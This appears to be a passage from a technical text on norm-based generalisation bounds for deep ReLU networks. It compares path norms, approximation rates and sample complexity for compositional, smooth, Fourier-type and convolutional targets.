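The length $\|x\|_2$ is $\pi$ times the average of $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ over all directions $w$. This representation has $\ell_1$ path norm 4, since $\|w\|_1$ averages $4/\pi$. Each of the two outer neurons adds a bias of size 1, so the whole representation has norm $2(4+1)=10$. For inputs in $[-1,1]^2$ and a loss of slope 1, about 250,000 examples are enough to bring the norm-dependent part of the generalisation gap below 0.1.

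For other compositions, depth greatly reduces the number of neurons but hardly reduces the norm. The tent function $1-2\,|t-\frac12|$ on $[0,1]$ needs two neurons with output weights of size 2, so its path norm is 4, ignoring constants and biases. Composing ten copies of it gives a zigzag with 1,024 linear pieces, which a deep network can represent with 20 neurons and a path norm of $4^{10}$, about 1 million. A two-layer network needs more than 1,000 neurons to represent the same zigzag, but its path norm is only twice as large, about 2.1 million.

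Parities behave similarly. For two bits, $x_1x_2=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(-x_1-x_2)-1$, which has norm 5. A tree of such products computes the parity of eight bits with norm 85, while the explicit two-layer representation from the section on finding certificates has norm 177. Both norms grow like the square of the number of bits.

### From a composed target to a sample size

In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) give the full argument for targets composed of functions of a few variables each. A graph with $L$ levels describes which outputs feed into which functions. In the simplest case, every function has $s$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha\ge1$, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The network's norm is the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, with an allowance for biases, and must not exceed $K$.

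The certificate starts from the function $t^2$, which a wide ReLU layer can approximate without its norm growing with the width. Squares give products through $xy=\frac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$, products give polynomials, and local Taylor polynomials approximate each function in the graph. Connecting these subnetworks multiplies their norms. The result is a network of depth $D=2L\lceil\log_2(s+r)\rceil+2L$, where $r$ is the largest whole number below $\alpha$, whose largest error is of order

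$$K^{-2\alpha/q},\qquad q=2L+(D+L)\,s .$$

The bound of Golowich and colleagues limits the generalisation gap to order $K/\sqrt n$. The squared approximation error is of order $K^{-4\alpha/q}$, and the two are equal at $K=n^{q/(2q+8\alpha)}$. The excess risk of the network that minimises the training error under this limit is then of order

$$n^{-2\alpha/(q+4\alpha)} .$$

The exponent does not depend directly on the number of inputs $d$. For a binary tree, in which every function combines two values, $L=\log_2d$. With $\alpha=2$ the exponent is $1/(4L+2)$, so halving the bound takes $4d^4$ times as many examples. The table compares this rate with the best possible rate without the tree structure, and with the rate that parameter-counting bounds give for such trees, up to logarithms.

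| Inputs | Norm bound, using the tree | Best possible, ignoring the tree | Parameter counting, using the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 64 | 67 million times | 130,000 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,024 | $4\times10^{12}$ times | $2\times10^{77}$ times | 2.8 times |

The norm-based theorem avoids exponential growth in $d$, but for trees with 64 inputs or fewer its rate is worse than a rate derived without using the tree structure. Unlike the parameter-counting bounds, it allows the network to be arbitrarily wide. Huang and colleagues do not know whether either half of their argument is sharp.

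Their rate for a function of an unknown low-dimensional projection also looks like it could be improved. For three relevant directions and a bounded slope, their exponent is $1/29$, while Bach's two-layer analysis gives $1/6$.

The paper motivates its setting with the fact that every efficiently computable function has a sparse compositional representation. The theorem also requires the functions in the graph to be smooth, and each added level lowers the exponent, so the guarantee for a long computation is very weak.

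### Limits on what a bounded norm can approximate

Some structure in the target is necessary, because depth cannot make up for a limited norm on smooth functions in general. Maiale and colleagues consider all functions on $[0,1]^d$ with derivatives bounded up to order $r$, where $d>2r$, and networks with $L$ layers whose product of largest row sums is at most $K$. For some function in the class, every such network has an error of at least order

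$$(K^2L)^{-r/(d-2r)},$$

however wide it is. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, and a rough version goes as follows. Place small bumps at $N$ grid points. Smoothness allows them a height of about $N^{-r/d}$, with any pattern of signs, so the class has complexity of at least this order on the grid. The networks' complexity there is only about $K\sqrt{L/N}$. If they approximated every function in the class to within much less than $N^{-r/d}$, they would have to match its complexity. Choosing $N$ so that the two quantities are comparable gives the bound.

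For $d=100$ and $r=2$, halving this lower limit requires multiplying the norm by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Depth enters only through $K^2L$, so quadrupling the number of layers has the same effect as doubling the norm.

### Slowly decaying frequencies

In the Fourier construction for two layers, a wave costs roughly the square of its frequency. Song, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, require only that

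$$\int\log_2(2+\|\xi\|_1)\,|\hat f(\xi)|\,d\xi$$

is finite, with $\xi$ measured in full cycles. Networks of fixed width $d+4$ and depth $m$ then have a root mean squared error of order $m^{-1/2}$. A wave with 1,000 cycles per unit length costs about 10 in this integral, while its two-layer norm on $[0,1]$ is about 25 million.

The saving comes from an exact formula for a wave with $n$ cycles,

$$\cos(2\pi nt)=-2\pi^2\int_{-1/2}^{1/2}\cos(2\pi r)\,\gamma_n(t,r)\,dr ,$$

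in which $\gamma_n$ is a piecewise linear pattern repeated $n$ times. The total weight in the integral is $4\pi$ for every $n$. Composing the pattern with a tent doubles the number of repeats, so about $\log_2n$ layers are enough to build it.

The number of layers grows only logarithmically in $n$, but this does not limit the weights. Each tent multiplies the path norm by about 4, so composing $\log_2 n$ of them makes it grow as $n^2$, as it does with two layers. This construction therefore does not improve a guarantee based on the path norm.

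The functions may still be learnable from a moderate number of samples, and Song and colleagues also estimate the Rademacher complexity of the space. Heuristically, this complexity can be small because the norm limits waves with frequency up to $T$ to an amplitude of about $1/\ln T$. The number of these waves that differ clearly on a fixed sample grows like a power of $T$, so their largest correlation with random signs grows only like $\sqrt{\ln T}$. But a generalisation guarantee based on this complexity requires a training method that controls the logarithmic norm, and weight decay does not.

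### Sparse connections

Products of norms are also smaller when each neuron has few inputs, as in convolutional networks, where every neuron in a layer applies the same small filter at a different position. If a filter of Euclidean length 1 appears at 1,000 positions, the full weight matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, and the product over five such layers is about 32 million.

A bound can charge for one neuron per layer instead. For a neuron with $s$ inputs $g_1,\dots,g_s$ and weight vector $w$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

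$$\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\sum_{j=1}^s w_j\,\sigma(g_j(x_i))\Big|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\sqrt s\,\max_{j\le s}\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(g_j(x_i))\Big| .$$

Each layer then contributes a factor of $\sqrt s$ times the largest norm of any of its filters, where $s$ is the number of weights per filter, regardless of how many positions the filters are applied at. With nine weights per filter, the $\sqrt s$ terms from five layers multiply to $3^5=243$. Galanti, Xu and colleagues developed bounds of this kind for sparsely connected networks in 2023.

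If different neurons receive non-overlapping patches of the input, and the input's squared length is spread evenly over these patches, even the factors $\sqrt s$ cancel. A neuron at the top of five layers receives input from $s^5$ patches, each with $1/s^5$ of the squared length, so the complexity depends on the full input length and the product of the filter lengths. Overlapping patches weaken this cancellation. The product of the filter lengths remains whether or not the patches overlap, and it doubles with every layer if each filter has length 2.
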